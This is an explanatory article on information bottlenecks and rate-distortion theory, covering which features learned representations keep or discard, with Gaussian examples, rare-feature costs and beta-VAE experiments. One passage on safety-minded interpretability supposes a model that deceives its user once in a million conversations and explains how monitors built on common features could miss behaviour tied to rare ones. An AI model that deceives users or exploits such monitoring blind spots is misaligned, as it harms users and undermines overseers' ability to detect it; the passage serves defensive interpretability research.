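# Information bottlenecks and the features that learned representations keep or discard

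## What it means for a representation to keep or discard a feature

A machine-learning model turns its input into a representation, an internal variable that the rest of the model uses in place of the input. A feature is any property of the input that the representation might encode, such as an object's position or the mention of a particular city. A representation with limited capacity cannot record every feature. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting messages, describes what the best possible code would keep under such a limit. Real models only approximate that code, and sometimes do something else entirely, but the theory provides terms for describing what they lose.

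Suppose someone has to describe an image in ten bits, that is, in ten yes-or-no answers. Ten bits distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions, so sender and recipient can agree on a codebook with at most 1,024 entries. If almost every image shows one coloured shape on a plain background, they could use all ten bits for position, which would place the shape on a 32-by-32 grid but leave no bits for its colour or outline. Or they could use six bits to place it on an 8-by-8 grid and the other four for sixteen combinations of shape and colour. Neither codebook has an entry for the occasional image with two shapes. Whether that matters depends on what the recipient needs the description for and how often such images occur.

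### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, measured uncertainty by a quantity called entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses tails will nearly always be right.

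Shannon proved that the entropy formula is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that meets three fairly modest requirements. Entropy should change smoothly with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and when a choice is split into stages, the entropies of the stages should add up, each weighted by how often that stage comes up. The weighting matters for rare features, because a follow-up question that arises on one input in a thousand adds only a thousandth of its own entropy to the total.

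Efficient codes work the same way. Shannon pointed out that telegraphy uses a single dot for the common letter E and longer signals for Q, X and Z. An efficient code gives a message of probability p a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits. An event with probability 1/1,024 therefore needs ten bits when it happens, which is all the bits available in the image example, but it adds only about a hundredth of a bit to the average over all inputs.

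Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Let X be the flip of a fair coin and Y a clerk's record of the result, which is wrong 11% of the time. Before seeing the coin, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the entry. Afterwards, the observer still has the entropy of an 11/89 coin, which is about 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is also about 0.5 bits. It is well below 1 bit, even though 89% of the entries are correct, because the observer can't tell which ones are wrong. If half the entries were wrong, it would be zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so the entry gives as much information about the coin as the coin gives about the entry. Some papers use nats, which are based on natural logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

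### Rate and distortion

The rate, I(X;Z), is the information that a representation Z carries about its input X. Random noise in Z adds to the entropy of Z but not to the rate, because the noise carries no information about X.

For a continuous quantity, such as a sound wave, perfect reproduction would take infinitely many binary digits. Shannon therefore asked how many bits suffice for reproduction within some tolerance. This needs a distortion measure d(x,z), a number for how bad it is to rebuild x from the code z. The rate-distortion function is then

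R(D) = the smallest I(X;Z) over all codes whose average distortion is at most D.

Shannon proved that a channel with a capacity of R(D) is enough to meet the tolerance as closely as desired, and that a smaller channel is not. For example, a thousand fair coin flips take a thousand bits to store perfectly, but only about five hundred if 11% of them can be wrong.

R(D) depends heavily on the distortion measure, which the theory leaves to the user to choose. Shannon's candidates for sound included squared error, absolute error and the share of words a listener gets wrong. Squared error over pixels favours large, high-contrast objects and gives little weight to a small one, however important it might be to a person. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) write in *The information bottleneck method* that an "arbitrary choice of the distortion function is in fact an arbitrary feature selection."

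### The information bottleneck

"The Information Bottleneck Method" introduces a second variable, Y, to determine which features matter. Its main example is speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so if Y is the words spoken, a code can discard most of the recording without losing information about Y. If Y is the speaker's identity, the same recording needs a different code, which keeps the timbre of the voice and can discard the words.

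The ideal would be a summary that holds everything X reveals about Y and nothing else. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, most distributions have no exact summary of that kind. There is then a trade to make, and the information bottleneck makes it by choosing the code that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

The first term is the relevance of the code, and β (beta) is the penalty on each bit of rate. A higher β means a tighter bottleneck.

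The example of the careless clerk illustrates the trade-off between rate and relevance. Let X be the coin and the target Y be the ledger entry. Storing the coin exactly has a rate of 1 bit and a relevance of 0.5 bits. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, give the best codes for this case, which store the coin with some deliberate errors. If the stored value is wrong 11% of the time, the rate falls to 0.5 bits and the relevance to about 0.29 bits.

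The meaning of beta varies between papers. In 1999, Tishby and colleagues minimised I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), with beta on the relevance term, so their beta is one divided by the beta used here. In their version, a beta of zero puts every input under a single codeword and a large beta gives a detailed code, the reverse of the behaviour above. The tutorial by Zaidi and colleagues uses both conventions. It states the objective with beta on the rate, but in its passage on Gaussian signals the code gains dimensions as beta rises, as it does in the 1999 version.

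A representation Z computed from X alone cannot carry more information about Y than X does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). For the same reason, once a layer has dropped a feature entirely, no later layer that receives only that layer's output can recover it.

By the same inequality, relevance can never exceed rate. So when beta is 1 or more, the penalty on rate is at least as large as the relevance gained, and no code scores better than an empty one.

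Tishby and colleagues also worked out the form of the best code. With beta on the rate, the probability of assigning input x to codeword z is proportional to

p(z) · exp(−D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares what x implies about Y with what the codeword implies about Y. In effect the divergence is a distortion measure, but one that follows from the choice of Y, so nobody has to pick it by hand. Two inputs with the same implications for Y can share a codeword for free, however different they look. The factor p(z) gives a head start to codewords that are already in wide use, so an unusual input ends up in a common group unless its implications for Y are different enough to outweigh that.

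The formula is hard to apply directly because p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the code, so one has to solve for all three together by repeated updating. The method also assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, which it isn't when training a neural network. People who train networks with a bottleneck therefore usually optimise a bound on the objective, estimated from samples.

### Four limits that share a name

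The word "bottleneck" gets attached to at least four different limits, and rarity plays out differently under each.

The theory above assumes a limit on bits per input. A beta-VAE, an image model whose training penalizes rate, works under roughly this kind of limit. Its code uses bits on a rare feature mainly for the inputs where the feature appears, which are also the only inputs where keeping it helps. As the feature gets rarer, the average number of bits it requires and the average benefit of keeping it both shrink, but the number of bits shrinks a little more slowly because rarer events have longer codewords.

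Other methods limit how many latents, or units of a code, are active at once. The main case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds another model's activations from a few active latents chosen out of many. The average number of latents active per input is called sparsity, or L0. L0 is a count of active latents, not bits, so it is not a rate. Which ten latents out of a thousand are active can carry up to 78 bits, and how strongly each is active can carry more. A latent reserved for a rare feature also adds nothing to the count on inputs that lack the feature.

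Total width, the number of latents or dimensions available, is a harsher limit on rare features, because a latent reserved for one is permanently occupied but only occasionally useful. Even so, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions that represent them overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. Rare features are less worth storing, but they are also easier to store because they seldom interfere.

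The number of training examples in which a feature appears also limits what a network can learn, whatever the capacity of the code. A network with plenty of spare capacity may still have no representation of a town whose name appeared twice in its training data, and widening the network would not by itself supply the missing examples.

A missing feature is weak evidence of why it is missing. If a wide sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no latent for some town, the sparsity limit may have excluded it, more common features may have taken up all the latents, the SAE's training data may have included too few examples of the town, or the underlying model may never have represented it.

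### Three senses of "discarded"

"Discarded" is just as slippery. In the strict sense a feature is absent from the code: Z carries no information about it, and by the data processing inequality no decoder of any power can recover it from Z. (Partial absence is common too. A code that records position on an 8-by-8 grid has lost the finer position and kept the coarse one.)

A feature can also be present but unusable by a given decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to make the point. Take a message and its RSA-encrypted version, where RSA is a standard cipher and the public key is known. With unlimited computation either can be worked out from the other, so the two have identical mutual information with anything one might want to predict. To a reader without that computation the encrypted version is worthless.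 Their definition replaces the ideal observer with a family V of permitted predictors:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

Here H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can reach given Z, and H_V(Y|∅) is the same without Z. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z) reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, the difference becomes the fraction of variance explained (FVE) multiplied by the total variance of Y. FVE, the usual score for an SAE, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the mean.

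Usable information violates the data processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it gives the reader much more usable information. Similarly, a network's layers can turn pixels into a form from which a simple classifier can predict the label. A problem arises when that form suits one decoder and the researcher uses another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation encoding Y in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with Y but low usable information.

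A feature can be easy to decode without having a latent of its own. Suppose a code represents an object's horizontal position h and vertical position v with two latents, h + v and h − v. Half the sum of the latents is h and half their difference is v, so a linear decoder recovers both exactly. But neither latent represents h or v alone, so someone who inspects the latents one at a time would find only mixtures. A latent that mixes several concepts is called polysemantic, and one that represents a single concept is called monosemantic.

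How much this last kind of loss matters depends partly on how one defines a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Under the first definition, h + v is as good a feature as h, so the code in the example has lost nothing.

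Different tests apply to different senses of keeping or discarding a feature. Searching an SAE's latents for a concept shows whether the concept has a latent of its own. Training a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the representation) shows whether linear decoders can use the concept. Strict absence is much harder to establish, because mutual information is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues note that one popular estimator can never exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in its batch. A batch of 1,024 therefore limits the estimate to ten bits.

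### Why rare features matter for safety

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity, many of them with safety in mind. Elhage and colleagues wanted methods that could list all of a model's features, since a partial list cannot rule out a harmful behaviour that depends on a missing feature. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully decomposing models towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include catching misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in deployment, and inspecting activations directly, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

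A monitor that watches for a particular behaviour does not need a complete list of the model's features, but it does need the ones involved when that behaviour occurs. Even if the behaviour is rare, those features may be common. A model that deceives its user once in a million conversations might do so with the same internal features that it uses to follow the plot of a spy novel, so a tool that captures only common features could still catch the deception. But if the behaviour depends on a rare feature, the usual scores barely change when that feature is missing. Suppose a feature appears on one input in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there. If those inputs are otherwise typical, dropping the feature lowers the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by about one part in a million.

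## What an optimal code keeps: Gaussian signals and rare events

The best code can be written down exactly for only a few kinds of signal, mainly Gaussian ones, whose values follow a bell curve. As capacity shrinks, the best code for a Gaussian signal drops whole components one after another instead of recording all of them less precisely. It drops the weak components, but a rare feature is not necessarily weak. A separate calculation, for features that are either present or absent, shows how much rarity itself counts against a feature.

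### Gaussian components under squared error

Take one Gaussian component and measure distortion by squared error. The component's variance, σ², is its average squared distance from its mean. A decoder that receives no bits about the component can do no better than guess the mean every time, which leaves an error of σ². Each bit of rate halves the typical error and so divides the squared error by four. Bringing the squared error down to D therefore takes

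R = ½ log₂(σ² / D) bits.

Suppose a signal has four independent components, with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and the code has to divide a limited number of bits among them. Each bit given to a component removes three quarters of its remaining error, so a bit helps most where the remaining error is largest. The best code therefore gives all its bits to the component of variance 16 until that component's error has fallen to 4. It then divides further bits equally between that component and the one of variance 4 until both have an error of 1. The component of variance 1 receives bits only after that.

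At every stage, all the components in use have the same remaining error. Engineers call this error the water level, and the procedure reverse water-filling. A component gets ½ log₂(variance / water level) bits if its variance is above the water level, and none otherwise.

| Water level | Bits for variance 16 | Bits for variance 4 | Bits for variance 1 | Bits for variance 0.25 | Total bits | Total error |
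|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

With no bits, the error would be 21.25. Spreading three bits evenly over the four components would leave an error of about 7.5, more than twice that of the best code.

A three-bit code of this kind holds no information about the two weakest components, so they are strictly absent from it. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018), a tutorial on turning signals into bits, applies the same scheme to frequency bands, such as those of a sound, and notes that at low rates the best code sends no information about the weakest bands.

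Training objectives usually penalize rate instead of fixing a budget, but the outcome is the same. If the objective is to minimize squared error plus β times the rate in nats, the water level is β/2, and the code discards every component with a variance below that. Linear VAEs, a simplified relative of the beta-VAE in the next section, have a similar cut-off.

Real features are rarely independent. Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources*, use the standard method of rotating the signal into uncorrelated directions and then water-filling over them. Suppose the left and right halves of a photograph each have a brightness with variance 1, and the two brightnesses have a correlation of 0.9. The uncorrelated directions are the shared brightness, with variance 1.9, and the difference between the halves, with variance 0.1. At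 a water level of 0.5, the code uses about one bit for the shared brightness and none for the difference, so it keeps most of both features but not how they differ.

Limited capacity alone does not force a code to omit components completely. Squared error also contributes, because it lets the decoder output the mean for any component it has no information about. This makes pictures blurry and unrealistic, so compression researchers sometimes also require the reconstructions to have nearly the same statistical distribution as the originals. Qian and colleagues prove that when both this requirement and the limit on squared error bind, every component gets a positive rate. The decoder has to produce realistic variation in every component, and without information that variation would be random, so even a little information about the true value reduces the error. By their formulas, the first hundredth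 of a bit removes about 12% of a component's error if the distributions must match perfectly, compared with 1.4% under squared error alone.

### When a target decides what matters

Squared error counts every component, whether or not anyone has a use for it. The information bottleneck counts relevance to a target Y instead, and Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem exactly for the case where X and Y are jointly Gaussian. The best code consists of weighted sums of the inputs with some Gaussian noise added. Each weighted sum pairs a direction in X with a direction in Y, and all that matters about the pair is its correlation, ρ (rho). With beta on the rate, the code keeps a component only if

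β < ρ².

Correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 therefore give thresholds of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Chechik and colleagues multiply the relevance term by beta, so their thresholds are the reciprocals, 1/ρ². In one of their examples, the squared correlation is 0.05, so their threshold is 20 and the best code at a beta of 15 still keeps no information.

Whether a component clears the threshold depends on the first small amount of information recorded about it. Suppose a component has a correlation of 0.6 with its part of Y. A very noisy record of the component, with a rate of 0.001 bits, carries about 0.00036 bits about Y, because the ratio of relevance to rate starts at ρ², or 0.36. The ratio falls as the record gets more precise, because more and more of the added detail is irrelevant to Y. So if the first small amount of information adds too little relevance for its rate, any further detail will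 too, and an optimal code leaves the component out entirely.

Above the threshold, the solution also gives the number of bits that each component receives:

R = ½ log₂ [ρ²(1 − β) / (β(1 − ρ²))]

To compare this with reverse water-filling, we can add a target Y to the same four components. The component with variance 16 is independent of Y. The other three are each correlated with a separate part of Y, with correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the component with the lowest variance has the highest correlation.

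| Variance | Correlation with Y | Threshold for beta | Bits at β = 0.5 | Bits at β = 0.2 | Bits at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The order is now reversed. The component with variance 16, which came first under squared error, comes last, and the code does not record it at any positive beta. Variance has no effect on the order because rescaling a component does not change its mutual information with other variables. For example, measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, which could move it to first under squared error but does not change its correlation with Y.

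There is still a kind of water level, which is the amount of relevant information left to extract. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, show that it is the same for every component in use. At a beta of 0.2, for example, the component with correlation 0.9 could provide at most 1.20 bits about Y, and the code extracts 1.04 of them. The component with correlation 0.6 could provide at most 0.32 bits, and the code extracts 0.16. Both have 0.16 bits left. The component with correlation 0.3 could provide at most 0.07 bits, which is below that level, so the code leaves it out.

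If Y is a single number, an optimal code keeps only one component, however many features X has. A code for predicting exam marks from hours of study and previous grades would store one weighted sum of the two, in effect the predicted mark, and neither feature separately. When there are several components, the objective doesn't determine how the code arranges them. Galstyan and colleagues point out that codes with overlapping, correlated components can score as well as codes with separate ones. An optimal code can therefore consist entirely of mixtures, like the latents h + v and h − v in the earlier example.

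In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) write the Gaussian solution as a fixed set of directions, each multiplied by a gain, and only the gains change with beta. Tightening the bottleneck shrinks components and eventually removes them, without changing what the remaining ones measure.

They also tried the same separation on images. They trained a network with no penalty on rate, froze it, and then trained only a compressor and a decoder for each of eight settings of beta. Averaged over the settings and four standard image datasets, accuracy was 65.6%, against 57.3% for networks trained end to end with the penalty. Most of the difference arose under strong compression, where the end-to-end networks collapsed. Those networks therefore probably lost some information because training failed, rather than because the limit required it.

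### Thresholds outside the Gaussian case

Sharp thresholds also occur when the data are not Gaussian. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, call a dataset learnable at a given beta if some code scores better than an empty one. They prove that each dataset has a single threshold for this, and they give a condition that guarantees learnability. Pick any group of inputs Ω, with total probability p(Ω). With beta on the rate, the data are learnable if beta is below

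[p(Ω) / (1 − p(Ω))] · E[p(y|Ω)/p(y) − 1]

where E is the average over the labels y that occur within the group. The group that makes this expression largest is what they call the conspicuous subset. It tends to be large, its members have predictable labels, and those labels are uncommon elsewhere.

One of their experiments used handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, with a fifth of the labels flipped at random. If the two digits are equally common and easy to tell apart, the expression comes to 0.36. The trained networks did no better than guessing until beta fell to about 0.31, or 3.25 in the paper's own convention. So between about 0.31 and 0.36, a better code than the empty one existed, but training didn't find it. This may be because such networks optimise only a bound on the objective.

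Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2019), whose result Wu and colleagues summarise, found that varying beta produces no real trade-off between compression and prediction when X determines Y completely, as an image of a digit normally determines the digit. With ten equally common digits, each bit of rate can add a full bit of relevance up to 3.3 bits, which is enough to identify the digit, and further bits add none. The best code for every beta between 0 and 1 therefore stores the digit and nothing else, and no value of beta makes it drop the distinctions between digits one at a time.

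Fixing the rate at, say, 2 bits forces a choice about which digits to merge, but the theory doesn't determine that choice. Any code that merges the digits into groups at a rate of 2 bits also has a relevance of exactly 2 bits. This is still true if some classes are rarer than others, so relevance alone gives no reason to merge the rare classes rather than the common ones.

### The price of a rare event

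Suppose a feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a code must either send it exactly or omit it. If the code omits it, the decoder's best guess is the average, p, and the mean squared error is p(1 − p). Sending the feature removes that error but takes an average number of bits equal to the feature's entropy. For small p, as Shannon noted, the entropy is close to p log₂(e/p), where e is about 2.718.

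| Probability p | Squared error removed | Average bits | Error removed per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0114 | 0.088 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000021 | 0.047 |

A feature that occurs once in a thousand inputs has 1/250 the total value of one that occurs half the time, but about a third of the value per bit. For a feature that occurs once in a million inputs, the value per bit is still about a fifth. If the value per bit required to keep a feature rises steadily, an optimal code drops rare features before common ones of the same size, but the threshold at which it drops them falls only with the logarithm of their frequency.

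The feature with p = 0.001 has a variance of about 0.001. In a Gaussian component with the same variance, even the first and most useful bits reduce error at a rate of only 0.0014 per bit, about one-sixtieth of the rate for the rare feature. The Gaussian component is slightly off its mean on nearly every input, so the code has to keep using bits for tiny corrections. The rare feature's variance comes almost entirely from a few inputs where the correction is large. Ranking features by variance alone, as reverse water-filling does, would badly underrate the rare one.

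The table leaves out partial codes, which might send the feature only sometimes or with some errors, but they make little difference. Wang and Gündüz (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling*, derive how much squared error the very first bits remove per bit for signals that mix several bell curves. Two extremely narrow bell curves, at 0 and at 1, are practically a yes/no feature. For these, the formula gives about 0.35 per bit at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.001, so the first bits still remove only about 3.5 times as much error per bit for the common feature as for the rare one.

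In a mixture, a whole type of input can be rare. If the encoder and decoder both know each input's type, the best code uses the same water level for all types, whatever their probabilities. Suppose 999 inputs in a thousand are ordinary, with variance 1, and the other is unusual, with variance 16. At a water level of 1, each unusual input gets 2 bits and the ordinary ones get none, so the average is only 0.002 bits per input. If the decoder does not know the type, Wang and Gündüz show that the extra rate is at most the mutual information between the input and its type, which in this example is no more than 0.0114 bits per input.

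### Coding together, or reserving a slot

A code that handles one feature on one input at a time cannot average 0.0114 bits, because a separate message about each input needs at least one binary digit, even if that digit is nearly always 0. At one digit per input, the feature with p = 0.001 gives 250 times less value per bit than the common one, rather than 3 times less.

The remedy is to code many inputs together. Shannon suggested marking each rare event with a special sequence, such as 0000, followed by the number of ordinary symbols before the next rare event. With one event per thousand inputs, the number takes about ten binary digits, so the scheme uses roughly fourteen digits per thousand inputs, compared with a theoretical minimum of 11.4. More generally, Shannon proved that coding N independent inputs together brings the average code length per input to within 1/N bits of the entropy.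 For this feature, the overhead could still be almost nine times the entropy with blocks of ten, but is less than a tenth of the entropy with blocks of a thousand. Longer blocks add delay because the encoder has to wait for the whole block.

A neural network usually has to encode each input as it arrives, but it can make a similar saving across features. Suppose a thousand independent features each occur once in a thousand inputs. A typical input contains only about one of them, and identifying it takes about ten bits. The full list of which features are present has an entropy of 11.4 bits, the same as the record of one such feature over a thousand inputs.

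Training a network with a penalty on rate involves no transmission, so in principle the penalty could equal the true rate. In practice it is usually higher. The standard penalty measures how far the code for each input lies from a fixed reference distribution, normally a bell curve. Tavakoli and Bose show that this equals the true rate plus a term for the mismatch between the reference and the overall distribution of the network's codes. A latent that is nearly always off, and far from zero when it is on, fits a bell curve poorly, so the penalty tends to overstate the rate of rare features.

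The comparison changes much more if every feature needs its own slot, as it roughly does in the sparse autoencoders discussed later. The value of a slot is then the total squared error it removes, which is 250 times smaller for the rare feature. Suppose there are ten features with p = 0.5 and a thousand with p = 0.001, all independent. A code limited by bits can store everything in an average of 21.4 bits, ten for the common features and 11.4 for the rare ones. A code limited by slots needs 1,010 slots to store everything. If it has only ten, it should use them all for the common features and drop every rare one, even though the rare features together account for more than a quarter of the total squared error.

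### Rarity and importance

All these comparisons used features of the same size. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's size, so a feature with p = 0.001 needs to be only about 1.7 times as large as one with p = 0.5 for keeping it to reduce the error by as much per bit. To reduce the error by as much per slot, it would need to be about 16 times as large.

How much a feature matters depends on the distortion measure, which is separate from how often the feature occurs in the data. Leaving a small tumour out of an encoded medical scan would add almost nothing to the squared error, even if half of all patients had one. If the distortion measure heavily penalizes missed tumours, the code should record them, which takes very few bits on average because tumours are rare.

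Zaidi and colleagues explain that the information bottleneck is equivalent to lossy coding under logarithmic loss. This loss is log₂(1/q) bits when the forecast gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, so it gives rare outcomes a lot of weight. Let Y be whether a patient has a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and suppose the scan always reveals it. Without any information from the scan, the loss for each patient with the disease is about ten bits, and flagging the disease takes about ten bits. Averaged over all patients, the flag's rate and relevance are both 0.0114 bits. The flag is worth keeping at any beta below 1, as would be a flag for a disease that affected one person in a million.

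A rare feature is less worth keeping if it only helps to predict something common. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a marker that guarantees recovery, and everyone else recovers half the time. Flagging the marker also has a rate of 0.0114 bits, but its relevance to recovery is only 0.001 bits, so it is worth keeping only if beta is below about 0.09. The condition from Wu and colleagues, applied to the patients with the marker, guarantees a non-empty code only when beta is below 0.001. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is too strict here because it covers only codes that differ slightly from the empty one. The disease and the marker are equally rare and take the same number of bits to flag, but flagging the disease reveals more about its target.

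## A beta-VAE trained on images of simple shapes

A beta-VAE comes closer than most neural networks to the optimal codes of the previous section because its training penalizes rate. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind trained a simplified version on pictures of a single white shape and gradually raised the model's capacity. Features appeared in the reconstructions one after another, starting with the shape's position and ending with its rotation. The order depended mainly on how many pixels each feature affected.

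### How a variational autoencoder limits information

In an autoencoder, an encoder network turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latents, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, limits how much information the latents carry by adding noise to them. Without noise, even a single latent with enough decimal places could identify every image in a dataset.

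For each image, a VAE's encoder outputs two numbers per latent, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The value of the latent is then

z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder receives only z. If the means for two images are closer together than the width of the noise, the decoder often cannot tell which image it should rebuild.

The encoder could get around the noise by spreading the means far apart or by making σ tiny. Training therefore penalizes both, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the bell curve for each image and the standard one. For one latent, in nats, it is

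KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL is zero only if μ is 0 and σ is 1, which makes the latent pure noise. If σ is the same for every image and the latent's overall variance stays at 1, the average KL is ln(1/σ), so halving σ adds one bit. Braithwaite and Kleijn (2018), in *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders*, used this relationship to limit the code's information in advance. With d latents and a fixed noise variance σ², the code can carry at most (d/2) log₂(1/σ²) bits. For example, ten latents with a noise variance of 1/4 can carry at most ten bits.

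In an ordinary VAE, the encoder learns σ, and the average KL is only an upper bound on the rate. As in the previous section, the gap is the mismatch between the standard bell curve and the overall distribution of the codes.

Training minimizes

reconstruction error + β × KL

The reconstruction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the actual image. An ordinary VAE has a beta of 1. Higgins and colleagues made beta adjustable in 2017 and usually set it above 1, which tightens the bottleneck. The objective resembles an information bottleneck in which the target Y is the image itself.

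### Raising the capacity

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) used dSprites, a set of images that each show one white shape on a black background. It has 737,280 images, one for each combination of three shapes (a square, an ellipse and a heart), six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions.

In their main experiment, Burgess and colleagues gave the model the true horizontal position, vertical position, size, shape and rotation for each image, so an encoder did not have to discover these features. The model multiplied each value by a learned factor and added a learned amount of noise, and a decoder reconstructed the image from the results. Training therefore had to determine only how precisely to transmit each feature.

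Instead of fixing beta, they set a target capacity C and minimized

reconstruction error + γ × |KL − C|

with γ (gamma) large enough to keep the KL close to C. They then raised C steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats while training a single model. Sample reconstructions from four points in the run show what the code had gained:

| Capacity (nats) | Features visible in the reconstructions |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Position |
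| 7.3 | Position and size |
| 15.4 | Position, size and shape |
| 23.8 | Position, size, shape and rotation |

The table lists capacities only at selected points, so features may have started to enter the code earlier than it shows. Size, for example, began to receive capacity at about 6 nats. Below 5 nats, the two position coordinates shared all the capacity equally, and the images were blurry. At 3.1 nats, each coordinate had 1.55 nats, enough to distinguish about five positions, so the code located each shape on roughly a 5-by-5 grid.

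The larger capacities need more careful interpretation. Identifying one of 737,280 images takes only 13.5 nats, so no code for dSprites can carry more information than that. At a KL of 23.8 nats, at least 10 nats must be mismatch with the bell curve. Such a mismatch arises easily here because a feature with three possible values, such as shape, produces three narrow clusters instead of a bell curve when the noise is small. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the order of the features than for the number of nats each one requires.

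Sankarapandian and Kulis (2021), in *β-Annealed Variational Autoencoder for glitches*, found similar behaviour in a full beta-VAE, whose encoder received only the images. They lowered beta from 100 to 1 during training, and the network learned the features one at a time, starting with those that improved the reconstructions most. In both experiments, though, a single network went through the whole range of capacities, so the features it had already learned could have influenced which came next. Training a separate network at each fixed capacity would be a stricter test.

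### Why position comes before shape

Burgess and colleagues attribute the order to the way the decoder's output is scored, which is pixel by pixel. Consider a white square 16 pixels wide, which covers 256 pixels. Different mistakes in redrawing it would get different numbers of pixels wrong:

| Mistake | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|
| Drawing the square somewhere else entirely | 512 |
| Rotating it by 45 degrees | 88 |
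| Shifting it sideways by two pixels | 64 |
| Making it 14 pixels wide instead of 16 | 60 |
| Drawing a disc of the same area | 46 |

Shifting the square by two pixels increases pixel error more than replacing it with a disc does. A person describing the picture might start with "a square", but knowing the shape would do little to reduce pixel error. So the "salient" features that a bottleneck is said to keep can only be those that are important by its distortion measure.

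Some capacity eventually goes to size because, as in reverse water-filling, a first bit about size comes to reduce the error more than another bit about position.

Rotation came last even though a 45-degree error affects more pixels than the wrong shape does. One likely reason is that a precise rotation takes more information to encode than a shape, since there are 40 rotations and only three shapes. Another is that the decoder can make only limited use of an angle until it also has the shape.

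Shape came late in this order because it has little effect on the pixels. Rarity played no part, since every image has a position, size, shape and rotation, and all values of each are equally common.

### Latents that carry nothing

In the linear case, where the encoder and decoder only form weighted sums, the cut-off has an exact formula. Suppose the decoder models each pixel as its own output plus Gaussian noise of variance s. Apart from a constant, the objective is then

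squared error / (2s) + β × KL

Multiplying the loss by 2s gives the squared error plus 2βs times the rate. The water level is half the weight on the rate, so it is βs.

The four components from the previous section have variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. If beta is 2 and s is 1, the water level is 2. The first component gets 1.5 bits, the second gets half a bit, and the other two get none. The latents for those two are random noise that doesn't depend on the image, which researchers call posterior collapse.

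Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, linked collapse in VAEs to the variance s. They point out that changing s has the same effect on training as changing beta, if the learning rate is also adjusted. Many public implementations leave s at 1, which sets a water level, even if unintentionally. With s fixed, the units of the data also matter. Storing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every variance by about 65,000, so many more components are above the same water level.

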